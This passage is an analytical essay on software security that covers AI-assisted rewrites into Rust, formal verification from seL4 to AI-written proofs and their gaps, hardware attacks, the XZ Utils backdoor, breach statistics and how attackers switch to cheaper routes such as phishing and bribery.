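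Making exploits harder to obtain has a drawback for defenders. In 2009 Geer warned on a security mailing list that a rising share of exploitable flaws was in private hands, because people are less likely to give away what was hard to obtain. Hardening may therefore leave an adversary with fewer exploits, but ones that outsiders know less about. The security company iVerify says that the methods needed to attack iPhones are still largely secret, although flaws have become easy to find. Secrecy can also fail suddenly, as it did when two iPhone exploit chains, Coruna and DarkSword, turned up in mass attacks in 2026. According to Calif, Apple's research found that MIE disrupts both, so they would be far less useful against the newest iPhones than against older ones.

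AI may weaken Geer's effect. Calif built its exploit in less than a week and reported it to Apple. If exploits become easy to build, researchers will have less reason to keep them secret.

### Can old code be rewritten at scale?

Android reduced its memory errors mainly by writing new code in Rust, while much of the old C and C++ stayed in place. Focusing on new code made sense when people had already spent years searching the old code for flaws. But AI models have since found very old flaws in Firefox, which strengthens the case for replacing old code as well.

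IFP proposes that a new organisation use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030, at a cost of about $100 million, or $1 a line. IFP estimates that this would save about $2 billion, a figure that partly assumes attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, at an average cost of $4.8 million each. When IFP published the plan in August 2025, translating even a medium-sized program by hand took several years of expert work.

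Less than a year later, Jarred Sumner tested the idea on Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how as many as 64 copies of Claude translated it into Rust in 11 days. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw only the result, looked for mistakes. They continued until the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, puts the cost of the AI at about $165,000, or 31 cents a line, and thinks three engineers would have needed a year.

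The new version fixed 128 bugs and was soon widely used. Willison (2026) confirmed from the installed files that it was running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The port also introduced 19 known bugs, mostly where the same code means different things in the two languages. For example, one check in the Zig version also performed a step the program needed. Rust removes checks of that type from finished programs, so the step was removed too. Another mistake lowered a limit on how many file names Bun could store, which let ordinary projects trigger an old error in the code. Rust crashed the program instead of letting it write outside its memory, and a crash would have been much less useful to an attacker than a memory error.

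Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the tests cannot justify so much trust. If they caught every bug, he says, the Zig version would not have had so many. This is a serious objection for mistakes in logic, since passing the old tests shows only that the two versions behave the same in the cases those tests cover. It is weaker for memory errors, because Rust's compiler checks for those without any tests.

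The compiler's checks do not fully cover unsafe blocks. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 of them in the port in May and concluded that about 9,300 could be removed, while about 4,000 would have to stay. The rewrite made Bun's own code safer, but Bun still relies on a JavaScript engine written in C++, which is one of its most exposed parts and the kind of program that Guido singled out as especially full of flaws.

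At Bun's cost per line, the AI work for IFP's 100 million lines would come to about $31 million, so the budget no longer looks unrealistic. Finding good tests may be harder than paying for the translation. Bun's tests worked unchanged on the new version because they were written in a different language from the program, but many small libraries have few tests. The uutils audit shows that a rewrite can go wrong by missing lessons contained in the old code. Users also have to adopt the new version, which can take much longer than installing a patch.

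Rewriting code in safer languages may still be worthwhile even if AI can find most of the flaws in existing code. In its essay *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) guesses that well-resourced projects could remove as much as 95% of their flaws by the end of 2026. Applied to Google's figure for C and C++, that reduction would leave about 50 memory-safety flaws per million lines, or 250 times Google's estimate for Rust. ISRG expects the move to safer languages to continue, partly because AI also makes it easier to translate the code.

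Large companies may be the first to replace their C and C++ code. In December 2025 Galen Hunt of Microsoft announced a goal of eliminating all of the company's C and C++ by 2030, with one engineer translating a million lines a month. Sumner's pace over 11 days was equivalent to about 1.5 million lines a month. But van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, doubts that success at Microsoft would help much with the old systems that handle taxes, payments and social security. Their owners would still have to maintain them for decades.

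## Can software be proved secure, and what does a proof leave out?

Formal verification lets developers choose what to guarantee about a particular program, whereas a memory-safe language gives every program written in it the same guarantee. The developers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must never do, and then a mathematical proof that the program meets it. A computer checks every step of the proof. If the proof is valid, the program has none of the flaws that the specification rules out.

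### A proof for a four-line function

Suppose that a function has to return item i of a list of length n. Programs usually count from 0, so the valid positions run from 0 to n − 1. A programmer might write:

```
if i < n:
    return item i
else:
    report an error
```

The property to prove is that the function never reads outside the list. A tester might try the first item, the last item, the position just past the end and a very large number, and the function would pass all four tests. But it would fail for i = −1. Because −1 is less than n, the function would read whatever is in memory just before the list. Testing every value is impractical, since a 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible values. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take nearly 600 years for a single list.

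Trying to prove the property would expose the mistake. A safe read requires both 0 ≤ i and i < n. The check establishes the second fact, but nothing establishes the first, so the proof cannot be completed. Once the programmer changes the check to 0 ≤ i < n, the proof has two short cases. If the check succeeds, both facts hold and the read is safe. If it fails, the function reads nothing. The proof doesn't depend on particular values of i and n, so it covers all of them.

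Loops take more work because the proof needs an invariant, a statement that is true before every round of the loop. Suppose a program adds up the list by starting at i = 0 and, as long as i < n, adding item i and then increasing i by one. Here the invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n. It is true at the start, and if it is true before a round, it is still true afterward. Together with the loop's test, i < n, it shows that every read is safe. In a large program, most of the effort goes into finding and proving invariants.

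The guarantee is also narrow. A function could stay within the list and still be wrong, either by always reporting an error or by returning the wrong item. Ruling out those failures takes a fuller specification.

### Why there is no universal checker

No tool can decide, for every program, whether it ever reads outside a list. If such a tool existed, it could be used to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. For any program P that never reads outside a list, we can write a new program that runs P and then does so. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P finishes, so the tool would reveal whether P finishes. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice generalised this result. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for all programs, any property of what they compute that some programs have and others lack.

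The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program. It still allows a tool that sometimes returns "don't know", and a person who understands one program well enough to prove something about it. Programmers can also avoid code that is hard to reason about. Checking a finished proof is easy, because it has a finite number of steps and each must follow from earlier ones. The limit therefore doesn't prevent a proof that a particular program lacks a particular kind of flaw, even though it led Spring to conclude that all software in use has undiscovered flaws.

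### seL4, a verified kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undo every other protection on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only basic jobs, such as dividing up memory and passing messages, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues presented the proof in *seL4* (2009), when the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C.

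They proved functional correctness, which means the C code does only what its specification allows. The specification describes what happens when a program asks the kernel for something. The proof matches each step the C code can take to a step in the specification, using a more detailed intermediate version. It covers anything the other programs on the machine might do, including attacking the kernel. If the proof's assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or hijack it with a malformed request.

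The proof took about 20 person-years, nine of them spent on general tools and libraries, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144. Many were simple slips such as typing mistakes, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. Changes also took a lot of work to verify. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took about a person-year because the feature broke invariants that other parts relied on.

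Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware, the compiler and 600 lines of assembly code were correct. They also left out the code that starts the kernel, so the proof covered about 7,500 of the 8,700 lines, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. In 2009 they had a separate proof about access control, the rules for what each program may access, but had not yet connected it to the C code. Later work connected the two and, on some processors, extended the proof to the compiled program.

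### A drone with the attackers already inside

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 against attacks in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). One of the test vehicles was Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Engineers divided its software into partitions running on seL4. The proof guaranteed that code in one partition could reach another only through channels the designers had allowed. It did not cover all the software inside the partitions, and nobody proved that the helicopter as a whole was secure.

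Hartnett (2016) reported in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* for Quanta Magazine that a hired team of attackers had six weeks in the summer of 2015 to take over the helicopter. DARPA gave them access to a partition that ran functions such as the camera. They could do what they liked there, but they never reached the flight controls. At the start of the programme, attackers could have taken over the same helicopter without much trouble.

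The attackers' six weeks of failure would be weak evidence of security on its own, since a state can keep trying for years. The proof is stronger evidence, and the trial mainly checked that the real machine behaved as the proof assumed. The trial tested only break-ins through software, not radio jamming or false GPS signals. Attackers who controlled the camera's partition could also have disabled the camera, which may be all an adversary wants to do to a surveillance aircraft.

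### 123 libraries in a few weeks

For years, few projects had the resources for a proof like seL4's. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software, so each already had small test programs that feed it input. Claude had to prove that each test would pass on every input up to a set size, not just those a fuzzer happens to try.

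EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that, for each entry point, the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The guarantee applies to programs compiled for the RISC-V processor design and run on a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. The proofs use a mathematical model of Linux rather than Linux itself.

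Because these proofs cover the compiled program, they do not depend on the compiler being correct, unlike the 2009 seL4 proof. But most phones and servers have ARM or x86 processors and run many threads at once, so the guarantee does not carry over to them automatically. Leip (2026) announced a similar proof for x86 the same month in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. It covers a Linux program from start to finish.

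The proofs also leave out any library function that the test programs never call. A library that never crashes can still do the wrong thing, such as accept a forged signature. Claude could not complete proofs for some of its targets, and it had to patch bugs in others first. For the patched targets, the guarantee helps only people who install the patched version.

Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal, announced in November, comes closer to proving security itself. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove properties of the machine code of Signal's main library. One is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages. The agents found no new flaws. When the researchers tried older versions of Signal with known flaws, the proof failed, according to the report Schneier (2026)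 quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. This is a useful check, because the flawed versions would have passed if the specification had been too easy to satisfy.

This guarantee is also limited, because it applies to a test program for one-to-one conversations, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps and key generation among the parts left out.

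### Could proof replace patching?

Galois, another verification company, found Mozilla's 423 fixes in a single month alarming. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, the company argues that defenders lose if security is a race to find flaws, because an attacker needs only one. It says that proving a critical component correct would instead be "the last patch you need".

The old objection to proving software secure was the cost. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, worked out that seL4's proof took half a person-day per line of code. At that rate, a program of 20 million lines, roughly the size of a modern browser, would need about 45,000 person-years. For most software, a proof would cost more than the flaws do.

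Kleppmann expected AI to change this, because a model can make mistakes and still be useful for writing proofs. The proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again, so its errors waste time but do no harm. Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, the proof's form hardly matters, as long as a proof exists. People used to structure their proofs carefully so that they could repair them after each change to the code. If a model can write a new proof instead, changes like the one that took the seL4 team a person-year require much less work.

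Results from autumn 2026 support this argument. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) gives the size of the October project, and *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an even faster project in pure mathematics.

| Proof | Written by | Lines of proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | People | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
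| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | Claude | 13 million | 11 days |
| 123 libraries, October 2026 | Claude | 180 million | A few weeks |
| Signal's library, November 2026 | DeepMind's AI agents | 6.5 million | Four weeks |

Line counts are a poor guide to difficulty, but the drop in time is too large to dismiss. Not long before, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude still needed a person to direct its work like a project manager.

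Very large programs are still hard to prove secure. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into the proof language Lean, one function at a time. By November the agents had covered 16% of it. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash CPython or corrupt its memory. But the proofs are about the Lean copy. The agents tested each function's copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, and the proof does not apply to any other input on which the two differ.

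For now, proof is most promising for small programs that much other software depends on. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk choice, if there is a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified version.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk comes from proving the wrong thing. A checked proof covers only its own model and specification, as *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out, and people still have to judge whether these match what they care about.

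The cryptography company Succinct saw how easily this can go wrong. Its system VEIL, which lets someone prove a claim without revealing the underlying data, relied on about 30 pages of new mathematics that no outside experts had reviewed yet. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes how Claude translated the arguments into Lean. Claude wrote both the proofs, which Lean checked, and the "trusted base", the definitions and theorem statements that only a human reader can check.

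The trusted base contained mistakes. In one, Claude defined dishonest participants who knew less at each stage than real attackers would. A theorem about such attackers can be true and still give no protection against real ones. Claude also tended to swap the order of "for every" and "there is". These swaps are easy to miss, but "every lock has a key that opens it" is a much weaker claim than "there is a key that opens every lock". Lean cannot catch either mistake, because the proof of the wrong statement is valid.

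In this case the harm was small. Even where a mistake had weakened a theorem, Claude had proved the paper's stronger version along the way. The exercise also revealed that the paper had overstated one of its privacy guarantees. The human work took one to two times as long as writing the paper, rather than the usual ten. Most of that time went on the trusted base, which Dalal now recommends writing by hand.

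A correct specification also doesn't help if the code departs from it. Category Labs, which is verifying a blockchain's software, reports that proofs about a design caught design mistakes but could miss places where the code differed from the design. The label "formally verified" can also hide how little a proof covers. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) examines a bug in another Succinct product. The company had announced that all the product's core components were verified. The proofs had established strong properties, but only for certain parts.

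### Bugs at the edge of the proof

Every verified program has to interact with something unverified, such as an operating system or a network. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified research systems that keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. The study found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Some of the bugs could crash a server or make it return wrong answers.

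The same pattern appeared in a data-compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a fuzzing test of 105 million runs. The test found no memory errors in the code generated from Lean, but it did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs depend on.

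### Hardware that breaks the rules

Proofs about software also assume that the processor and memory work as described. Spectre, a group of attacks disclosed in January 2018, shows how that assumption can fail even for the four-line function with its corrected check.

To save time, a processor often guesses the result of a check before it has the data to evaluate it. If i has been valid many times, the processor guesses that it is valid again and reads item i in advance, even when i is far outside the list. It discards the result once it detects the mistake. By then, the program may have used the secret value it read to choose another location to read, and the processor has copied the contents of that location into its cache, a small, fast memory. By timing later reads, an attacker can find which location loads fastest and use that to work out the secret value. The program's results still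 match the proof, but the proof does not rule out this leak because the specification does not cover timing.

Rowhammer breaks a different assumption, that memory keeps its contents until a program changes them. Memory chips store data as electric charge in tightly packed rows. Rapidly reading the same rows hundreds of thousands of times can disturb neighbouring rows enough to turn a 0 into a 1. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The following year, Google researchers used the effect to give an ordinary program control of a Linux machine. On a computer like Little Bird's, a flipped bit in the tables that separate the partitions could open a way between them, even if every program had used only the memory it was allowed to use.

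Both attacks usually require the attacker to be running code on the machine already. Few known intrusions have relied on them, probably in part because attackers have had easier options. Proofs would remove some of those options. Hardware flaws are also hard to repair, because the owner cannot patch the chip. Software can work around some of them, but this often slows the machine.

### Problems that may not stay hard

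Proofs about encryption usually depend on an unproved mathematical claim. They show that anyone who could break the encryption could also solve a problem that experts believe is too hard to solve in practice. For RSA, a widely used type of encryption, the problem is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. Nobody has proved that this is hard. If it turns out to be easy, a proof based on its difficulty will still be valid, but it will no longer show that the encryption is secure.

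From 2020 until September 2026, the largest RSA challenge number that anyone had publicly factored was 829 bits long. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Both had AI agents adapt existing software to run on graphics processors. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of these processors could now break 1,024-bit RSA keys.

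The records came from running a known method more efficiently, so they do not show that factoring is easier than mathematicians thought. By the standard formula for that method's running time, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one. A 2,048-bit number, the usual minimum for new keys, takes tens of billions of times as much. Old equipment with 1,024-bit keys is in danger, but newer keys are safe unless somebody finds a much better method or builds a large quantum computer. Signal has prepared for quantum computers by adding a problem to its handshake that they are not expected to solve.

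### Are the gaps easier to guard?

Defenders of verification accept these gaps but reply that they are much smaller than the program itself. Klein and colleagues argued that seL4's specification is easier to check than its C code because it is a third the size and uses simpler ideas. This was their answer to the objection that a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as its specification. In the Signal project, the 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which is still three times the length of seL4's C code. But part of this describes how the processor works, and later projects can reuse that part once somebody has checked it carefully.

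The strongest evidence for the reply comes from compilers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. They found a few bugs in its unverified parts, but in the verified part, they used six years of processor time and found none of the errors they had found in every other compiler.

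The places where proofs fail are also predictable. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test the boundaries of verified systems, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. A defender who knows that the remaining flaws must lie in a few thousand lines of code can search those lines far more thoroughly than a whole browser.

An adversary can also read the list of assumptions, and will concentrate on the weakest. It can also bypass the verified part. The proofs about Signal's library do not protect someone whose phone contains spyware that reads messages from the screen, or who is tricked into giving an attacker access to their account.

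## What can an attacker still do when the software holds?

An attacker who tricks a Signal user instead of breaking Signal's code is doing what economists call substitution, switching to the next cheapest option when one becomes more expensive. If attackers can switch easily, hardening software hinders them much less than you would expect from the rising price of exploits.

### What closing a route is worth

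As an invented example, suppose that a spy wants a company's plans. An exploit would cost $200,000, deceiving an employee $300,000 and bribing one $600,000. The company hardens its software until an exploit costs $5 million, so the spy deceives an employee instead. Exploits now cost 25 times as much, but the spy's bill has risen by only half. In general,

gain from closing the cheapest route = cost of the next cheapest route − old cost of the closed one

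which here is $100,000. Hardening the software further adds nothing until the company also makes its staff harder to deceive. But if the plans are worth only $250,000 to the spy, the extra $100,000 is enough to make the attack pointless. The same work can stop one attacker and barely slow another.

Research on terrorism offers some of the best evidence that attackers switch methods when one is blocked. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analysed international attacks from 1968 to 1988. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. Fortified embassies suffered fewer sieges, but assassinations rose. Enders found that other attacks replaced hijackings one for one, according to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*. The replacements may still have done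 less harm than the hijackings would have.

Enders and Sandler also found that some kinds of attack are complements, meaning they rise and fall together. Exploits and stolen passwords are partly complements, since the PaperCut attacker used exploits to collect passwords. When exploits fail, some of the substitutes for them also become harder to use.

### Six ways around hardened software

The simplest substitute is to log in with a password that the attacker has guessed, bought from a thief or collected with malware. Attackers can also steal a session token, the data a website gives a browser after login so the user doesn't have to enter the password on every page. Anyone who holds a valid token can usually act as that user. In 2024, attackers used stolen login details to take data that companies had stored with Snowflake, a cloud service. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*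 (2026) cites this campaign as a typical case.

Staff can also be tricked into giving attackers access. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response business, describes criminals who phoned company help desks, posed as employees and asked for new passwords and changes to multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. In early 2025 another group phoned employees and persuaded them to approve a doctored version of a business app, which gave the group access to their companies' data.

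Some attackers get themselves hired. North Korean IT workers have taken remote jobs under false or stolen identities, mainly to earn money for the regime. Half of the cases Mandiant investigated went unnoticed for about four months or more. Mandiant also found criminals who had bribed contractors for access.

Wrong settings are also flaws, but a patch from the software's maker may not remove them because they are part of one owner's set-up. In a summary also titled *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant executive Kutscher (2026) explains that ransomware groups have used badly configured templates in a Windows service that issues digital identity certificates. The templates let them create administrator accounts that still work after the company changes its passwords.

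A trusted supplier can expose a customer whose own systems are sound. In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, an add-on for the customer-records service Salesforce, to copy data belonging to Drift's customers. Verizon lists Google, Cisco and the security company Zscaler among the victims. The channel a supplier uses to deliver software updates can be even more useful to an attacker, as NotPetya showed.

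An attacker who only wants to stop a service can flood it with traffic, because even flawless software can run out of capacity. According to Verizon, a network of 300,000 hijacked devices sent one target 29.7 terabits per second in October 2025, a record at the time. Filtering and spare capacity help, but the target cannot fix the hijacked devices because they belong to other people.

### How somebody put a flaw into XZ Utils

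An attacker who cannot find a flaw can try to add one. The best-documented attempt targeted XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained them for more than a decade, unpaid and largely alone.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the plot to 29 October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless change, followed by more useful work. In spring 2022, strangers complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand the project over. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". The strangers' email addresses appeared nowhere else online, so the attacker probably invented these people. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and Jia Tan's first release came out in March 2023.

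The real target was OpenSSH, the remote-login tool that Guido had cited as a program with few flaws. OpenSSH does not itself use XZ, but several versions of Linux modify it to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services, and systemd's code library loaded XZ's library. Przymus and Durieux (2025) suggest in *Wolves in the Repository* that the attacker chose XZ for this connection and because the project was quiet, with a single maintainer.

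Jia Tan also weakened the project's checks. Jia Tan began receiving the reports from Google's OSS-Fuzz, then made its tests run without a feature that the attack would later need. In February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code in files that looked like samples for testing compression. The script that activated it was in the packaged download but not in the public source code, where reviewers would normally look.

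Once installed, the code replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check signatures at login. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could then run commands on the machine without logging in. Another spy agency that discovered this backdoor could not have used it without that key, whereas it could have used an ordinary flaw.

The first release with the backdoor came out on 24 February. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using too much processor time. A failed login that should have taken 0.3 seconds took 0.8. Freund announced the cause on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). By then, the backdoor had reached few Linux systems beyond pre-release versions.

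A memory-safe language would not have prevented this attack, because the code did what its writer intended. A proof about the public source code would not have covered the script in the download. On 5 March the systemd developers accepted a change that stopped their library from loading XZ automatically. Removing that unnecessary connection would apparently have defeated the attack once the change reached users.

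The attacker spent nearly two and a half years on the plot, and Freund discovered the backdoor five weeks after its release. Few criminals would wait years for a return, but an intelligence agency might. Przymus and Durieux warn that automation could reduce the work such attacks require. Freund needed luck to find the backdoor, so this failure is weak evidence of how often other attempts succeed.

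### How break-ins began in 2025

Mandiant's figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. The table shows the share of break-ins that began in each way. A dash means Mandiant gives no separate figure.

| How the attacker got in | All cases | Ransomware | Cloud services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 32% | 27% | 6% |
| Deception by phone | 11% | – | 23% |
| Access gained earlier by another group | 10% | 30% | – |
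| Stolen login details | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Malicious or hacked website | 8% | 10% | – |
| Deception by email | 6% | – | 15% |
| Insider | 6% | – | 14% |
| Supplier or other third party | 5% | – | 17% |
| Guessed passwords | – | 20% | – |

Exploits were the most common attack method in Mandiant's cases for the sixth year in a row. Deceptive email fell from 22% of cases in 2022 to 6%, while deception by phone rose to second place. Kutscher attributes this to attackers switching to live conversation because email filters had improved. Mandiant also changed how it classifies deception, which may account for part of the shift.

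The latest report from Verizon, a US telecoms company, combines records from almost a hundred organisations and covers more than 22,000 data breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Of the breaches it analysed by entry route, 31% began with an exploit, up from 20% a year earlier. Phishing, which Verizon defines as deceptive messages that need no live conversation, held steady at 16%. Stolen login details fell from 22% to 13%, but would have been at 16% without a new category for live deception, which accounted for 6%.

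Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the rise in exploits came before the surge in AI flaw-finding, and Verizon blames slow patching. A US government list tracks flaws that attackers are known to use, and organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in their systems, down from 38% a year earlier. Faster patching alone would not have been enough, because the three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers use most often were zero-days, which are exploited before a patch is available.

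If every exploit had failed, break-ins would have fallen by about a third if none of those attackers had switched to another route, or by about a sixth if half of them had found another way in. The true effect could be larger, because exploits also help attackers steal the passwords they use elsewhere. It would also vary by industry. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) traces 38% of breaches in manufacturing to exploits, but only 20% in healthcare.

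### Intrusions that the figures miss

Both reports can count only detected intrusions, and investigators often cannot tell how the best-hidden ones began. Kutscher describes spies who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of how these spies got in was gone by the time anyone noticed them. The figures are therefore least reliable for the well-funded adversary that matters most here.

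Verizon links state-backed groups to about 15% of breaches and organised criminals to most of the rest, so its totals mainly show what works for criminals. Its figures on how attackers get in also exclude breaches caused by mistakes or by people misusing their own access, so they omit many cases involving incorrect settings or insiders.

Some year-to-year changes may come from how Verizon collects data. This time it gathered more records in bulk from large extortion campaigns, and a campaign that uses one exploit against hundreds of companies can raise exploits' share of breaches. Verizon also reports that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30%. But that number includes flaws in software the victim had bought, so it greatly overstates how often attackers came in through a supplier.

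Neither report records what each attack cost or how many attempts failed, so nobody can calculate how much an attacker loses by switching.

### Substitutes have costs too

Attackers still use exploits, which suggests that the alternatives are often worse. According to Mandiant, at least four groups probably used the same secret flaw in SAP's business software before a patch came out in April 2025. They would have had little reason to if a phone call could have got them the same access as easily and quietly.

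Deceiving people by phone requires a convincing caller for each victim, whereas the PaperCut attacker broke into 78 organisations in an hour. AI could reduce this difference. Verizon studied 793 malicious users of Anthropic's models and found that phishing made up 44% of the methods of gaining access they sought help with. But phishing's share of actual breaches had not risen, so by late 2025 there was little sign that AI had made it more successful.

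An attacker who deals with people also creates witnesses. An employee can report a bribe, and a fake employee has to keep up the act every day. Verizon reports that Amazon stopped more than 1,800 North Korean attempts to get remote jobs by spotting a delay of 110 milliseconds in the workers' typing.

A substitute for a software exploit may also fail to give the attacker what they want. A stolen email password cannot turn on a phone's microphone, and a flood of traffic cannot copy a document. Substitutes also generally scale badly. Supplier attacks are the main exception, because one stolen set of tokens can open hundreds of customers' accounts.

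### Logins that resist phishing

Defenders can close some of these routes as well. Ordinary MFA codes are a weak barrier, because a victim can read one out over the phone or type it into a fake page that passes it to the real site. A hardware login key, a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly, prevents this. When the user registers the key with a website, the key creates two linked numbers. It keeps the private one and gives the site the public one. Each login then has four steps:

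1. The site sends a new random number.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is really connected to.
3. The key signs both with its private number.
4. The site uses the public number to check the signature, and also checks that the address is its own.

If the user is on a fake page, the signed message contains the wrong address and the real site rejects it. The user has no code to read out, and an attacker can't reuse an old signature because the random number changes each time. Passkeys, which are built into many phones and computers, work the same way.

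Hardware keys protect only the login itself. An attacker can steal the session token afterwards, or persuade a help desk to register a new key. The employees who approved the doctored business app could have logged in with hardware keys and still approved it. Hardware keys also don't protect the tokens that connect one program to another, like those stolen from Drift, because no person is involved who could use a key.

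Many organisations have not finished introducing even ordinary MFA. In one set of data Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had an administrator account without MFA on a cloud platform. The figure for Snowflake was lower, at 14%, probably because the 2024 thefts had prompted its customers to add MFA.

### Who loses most when exploits fail?

Companies that sell phone spyware would lose the most, because their main product is a chain of exploits that works remotely. Their government customers would also suffer, especially those without the skills to develop another method. An attacker who targets a careful person's phone can't deceive a help desk or bribe a colleague to get in, so the remaining options may require physical access to the phone.

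Ransomware groups would work more slowly and reach fewer victims, but many could still buy access from other criminals or guess passwords. Thieves who take data from cloud services would be affected very little, since only 6% of those break-ins start with an exploit.

A major intelligence agency has the resources to recruit insiders or spend years infiltrating a supplier. It would still lose a way to spy on many people remotely without being noticed, and the alternatives would expose more of its staff and operations. It would lose the most capability against individuals with well-protected phones and the least against large organisations, which have thousands of employees to deceive and many suppliers to infiltrate.

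## Is perfect security a sensible goal, and how much security is enough?

To achieve perfect security, a defender would have to fix every flaw and close every one of these routes, because one bribed employee would defeat it. That requirement is the same whether the system holds a restaurant's menus or a bank's accounts. Practical security, by contrast, depends on who is attacking and what they would gain. The invented company in the earlier example had practical security against a spy who valued its plans at $250,000, but would not have had it against a rival willing to pay $1 million.

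"Perfect" can also mean that one part of a system has one property without exception, which is what seL4's proof is meant to establish. A part can be perfect in this sense even if the whole system is not, and this narrower goal is much easier to justify.

### Value, locks and punishment

*Computer Security in the Real World*, an essay from the early 2000s by the Microsoft computer scientist Butler Lampson, argues against perfect security as a goal. Lampson asked why almost all computers were still easy to attack after thirty years of security research, and answered that security outside computing was never perfect either. Anyone can break into most houses. A burglar weighs the value of the goods against the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Locks keep out casual intruders, and the police and courts deter most of the others.

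Perfect defences exist for some things, but in Lampson's words "they cost too much". After a century of practice, banks can make safe deposit boxes that keep out determined thieves. But the boxes are expensive and inconvenient, so people use them only for things they seldom need and could not easily replace. For everything else, they compare the cost of protection with the likely cost of recovering from a loss, and often accept the risk.

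Secure computer systems are complicated, so people make mistakes in building them and setting them up. Security also gets in the way of other things people want. One large company had left the administrator password blank on more than half of its database servers. Lampson could still see why people expected more of computers, because software is cheap to copy, never wears out, and can't be attacked with physical tools.

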